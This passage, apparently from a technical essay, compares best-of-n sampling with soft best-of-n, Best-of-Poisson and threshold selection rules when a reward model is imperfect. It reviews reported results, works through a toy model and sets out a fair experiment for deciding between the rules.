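| Khalaf and colleagues, altered scores | About 10% better from about 50 draws on | Same n |
| Khalaf and colleagues, trained proxies | Matches the peak, then stays almost flat | Its own best n |
| Aminian and colleagues, weak reward model | Smaller decline in large pools | Same n |
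| Khattar and colleagues, robot movements | 1.3 to 4.4 points more tasks completed safely | Same n (75) |
| Huang and colleagues, GSM8K, smallest reward model | Accuracy up 0.9% instead of down 5.6% | Same sample limit (8,192) |
| Gui and colleagues, 65 combinations | 0.7 points more accurate on average | Same n (32) |

In the one row where best-of-n uses its best n, the soft rule only ties with it. Gui and colleagues also found that limiting n did about as well as their soft choice.

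InferenceTimePessimism, the randomized method from Huang and colleagues, has the same difficulty. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that, for most pairings of language model and reward model, it struggled to beat best-of-n when n was set to the best value for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block write that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Adam Block co-wrote both of these papers as well as the one that introduced InferenceTimePessimism.

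The baseline can matter more than the method. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-n peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. The paper's method reached 81.1% at n = 512, 9.6 points above best-of-512 but only 1.8 points above the best-of-n peak. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so almost any rule that avoided this collapse would compare well with best-of-512.

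That method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, treats a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual, and subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. At the n where it performed best, it reached 82.6% on GSM8K, 3.3 points above the best-of-n peak. It involves no random choice, and it uses extra information about each answer that isn't available to a random choice among the same scores.

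The gains that Khattar and colleagues report are also less certain than they look. They compared four values of β on the same tasks they used to report results, with 600 attempts per setting. If the attempts were independent, the largest gain, 4.4 points, would be about one and a half standard errors. The best soft choice with a faulty simulator also completed more tasks safely (53.0%) than best-of-75 with an accurate simulator (49.8%). Some of the gain may therefore be luck or due to something other than the simulator's errors, such as a score that covers only the next five control steps.

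One group of their tasks allows a direct comparison with drawing fewer candidates. The robot had to work safely around simulated humans, and the simulator exaggerated how strongly its arm responded. Best-of-30 completed 82% of attempts safely, best-of-75 completed 70%, and soft best-of-75 at β = 16 completed 68%. The result is only suggestive, since each figure comes from 50 attempts and Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed a decline.

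### Why the peaks are so close

For the toy reward, the best settings of the three rules are:

| Rule | Best setting | Average draws | Peak true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 | 0.679 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ ≈ 12.4 | 13.4 | 0.667 |
| Tilted distribution on proxy quantiles | β ≈ 13.5 | 13.5, if a Poisson count sets the pool size | 0.666 |

A rule's expected true reward is the average of the curve r\*(u) over the distribution of quantiles u that the rule returns. Two rules can therefore differ in expected true reward only if their distributions differ. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

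For all but the smallest pools, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same mean quantile is less than 1/(2n²), so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is less than 1/(2n). The two rules can therefore differ by at most about 4 percentage points at n = 12 and half a point at n = 100. Best-of-Poisson at μ = 12.4 is within about half a point of its matching tilt. These limits hold for any true-reward curve, including one with several peaks. The rules can differ substantially only when the best n is very small, by up to about 11 points at n = 3.

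Drawing fewer samples is a kind of soft choice. Suppose a developer has already drawn 80 answers, picks 12 of them at random and returns the best of the 12. This is exactly best-of-12. It returns the top-scoring answer of the 80 with probability 15.0%, the second with 12.9% and the third with 11.1%. A soft choice at β = 13.5, with each answer's quantile estimated from its rank among the 80, gives 15.4%, 13.0% and 11.0%.

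### Rules with a different shape

Sriraman and Block prove a related result for win rate. Let ε be the share of pairs of reference-model answers that the proxy ranks wrongly. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, best-of-n's win rate falls short of any target distribution's by at most nε plus a coverage term, which is the part of the target's probability that exceeds n times the reference model's. As n grows, the coverage term falls and nε rises. They also prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no selection rule, random or not, can guarantee a smaller loss than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

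Their variant draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M, which is a quantilizer applied to a finite pool. Its loss is at most of order Mε, plus the coverage term at M, plus 1/N. M takes over the role of n, so a larger pool no longer does harm. But M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever performance doesn't have to hold up as the pool grows.

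Even with a worst-case guarantee, methods can perform differently on a particular problem, and in the toy problem the difference is large. Picking at random from the top 11 of 80 answers gives an expected true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for best-of-12. A threshold that accepts only the top 13.5% of answers gives 0.80 and needs just 7.4 draws on average.

The threshold rule beats best-of-12 because the toy reward is high only in a narrow band of quantiles around 0.92. Best-of-12 takes 18% of its answers from below the 86.5th percentile and 11% from the top 1%, where true reward is close to zero. The threshold rule takes none from below that percentile and 7% from the top 1%. The threshold rule also wins on the other invented curve, u − u¹⁶, where accepting the top 34% gives an average true reward of 0.66 and best-of-4 gives 0.60.

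A randomized rule can therefore beat a tuned n, but exponential weights on quantiles are too similar to best-of-n to do so by much. Among the flatter rules, a threshold requires knowing the score distribution for each prompt, and picking from the top 11 of 80 takes many more samples than best-of-12. Picking from the top 11 also lowers quality when the score is reliable, since its mean proxy quantile is 0.93, compared with 0.99 for best-of-80.

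### What the score gaps can add

Soft best-of-n can also use raw scores, in which case it no longer closely matches best-of-n. The same β can then spread the choice across several answers on one prompt and almost always pick the top answer on another. At β = 20, it picks the top answer 33% of the time from a pool with scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, but 99.5% of the time from a pool with scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. No choice of n or μ can produce this difference, because best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson use only the order of the scores.

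Suppose, as an invented example, that right and wrong answers are equally common on every prompt. On half of the prompts, the proxy scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. On the other half, it scores right answers 0.50 and wrong answers 0.52. Best-of-n is correct with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ on the first half and 0.5ⁿ on the second, so its average accuracy is 50% at every n. A soft choice at β = 5 from a large pool is correct 99.3% of the time on the first half and 47.5% on the second, for an average of 73%.

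The advantage reverses if the large gaps are the misleading ones. If right answers lead by 0.02 on half of the prompts and trail by 1 on the other half, the same soft choice picks the right answer 27% of the time, while best-of-n stays at 50%. Whether raw scores help depends on whether the reward model is right more often when the gap is large. A developer can check this by measuring how often the reward model orders pairs of labelled answers correctly at small and large gaps.

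### Other benefits and costs

A soft rule is sometimes presented as protection against choosing n badly when the best n is unknown. With bounded scores and a fixed β, the result approaches a limit as the pool grows. In the toy problem, soft selection on quantiles at β = 13.5 stays near 0.67 in very large pools, while best-of-800 gets only 0.04. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend tuning their own method's regularization and then drawing as many answers as the budget allows.

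But the developer now has to choose β, and a bad β does about as much harm as a bad n. Doubling n from 12 to 24 lowers the toy reward by 10%, and doubling β from 13.5 to 27 lowers it by 12%. The soft rule protects against a pool that is too large, but limiting n does too, and it avoids generating the extra answers. The soft rule is more useful when the pool already exists for another reason, such as a service comparing many answers to estimate its confidence. Even then, the developer could take the best of a random subset.

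The costs are easier to measure:

- Extra samples: in the toy problem, soft best-of-80 generates and scores 68 more answers than best-of-12 for about the same true reward.
- Occasional poor picks: at their best settings in the toy problem, best-of-12 returns an answer from the lower half of the proxy ranking once in about 4,100 prompts, compared with once in about 1,000 for Best-of-Poisson and once in about 850 for the tilt. These picks are rare at this strength, but more common when selection is weaker.
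- A second setting: β depends on the spread of the scores as well as on their errors. Khattar and colleagues divided scores by their typical spread before applying β, and that spread was more than four times as large for one kind of simulator error as for the other two. The β that completed the most tasks safely still varied, from 2 to 16.

### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would tune both rules on one set of prompts and score them on another. It would use the best n up to some limit for best-of-n and the best combination of n and β for soft best-of-n, with both rules generating and scoring the same average number of answers. The researchers would choose the pairings of language model and reward model before seeing which ones decline. They would tune both rules on the same labelled answers, since a rule with two settings has more opportunity to fit noise.

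Running soft best-of-n once with raw scores and once with quantiles would show whether any gain comes from the sizes of the score gaps. Adding a random pick from the top few answers would test the flatter kind of rule. The settings could also be tuned on one task and applied to another, where a method meant to help when the best n is unknown should do well.

Such a test needs many prompts. Suppose exactly one of the two rules is right on 10% of prompts. An 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one percentage point, at the 5% significance level, would then require about 8,000 prompts if each is run once. Averaging over many random pools per prompt would reduce that number.

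Existing studies cover parts of this design. Gui and colleagues tested their limit on n on separate prompts, but their soft choice used ranks rather than score gaps. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tested its tuned weights on separate questions, but compared them with best-of-n averaged over pool sizes instead of at a tuned n. Khattar and colleagues held out some tasks when fitting the weights of their safety and progress scores, but not when comparing values of β. None of the three studies tuned both rules and compared them on separate prompts with equal compute.
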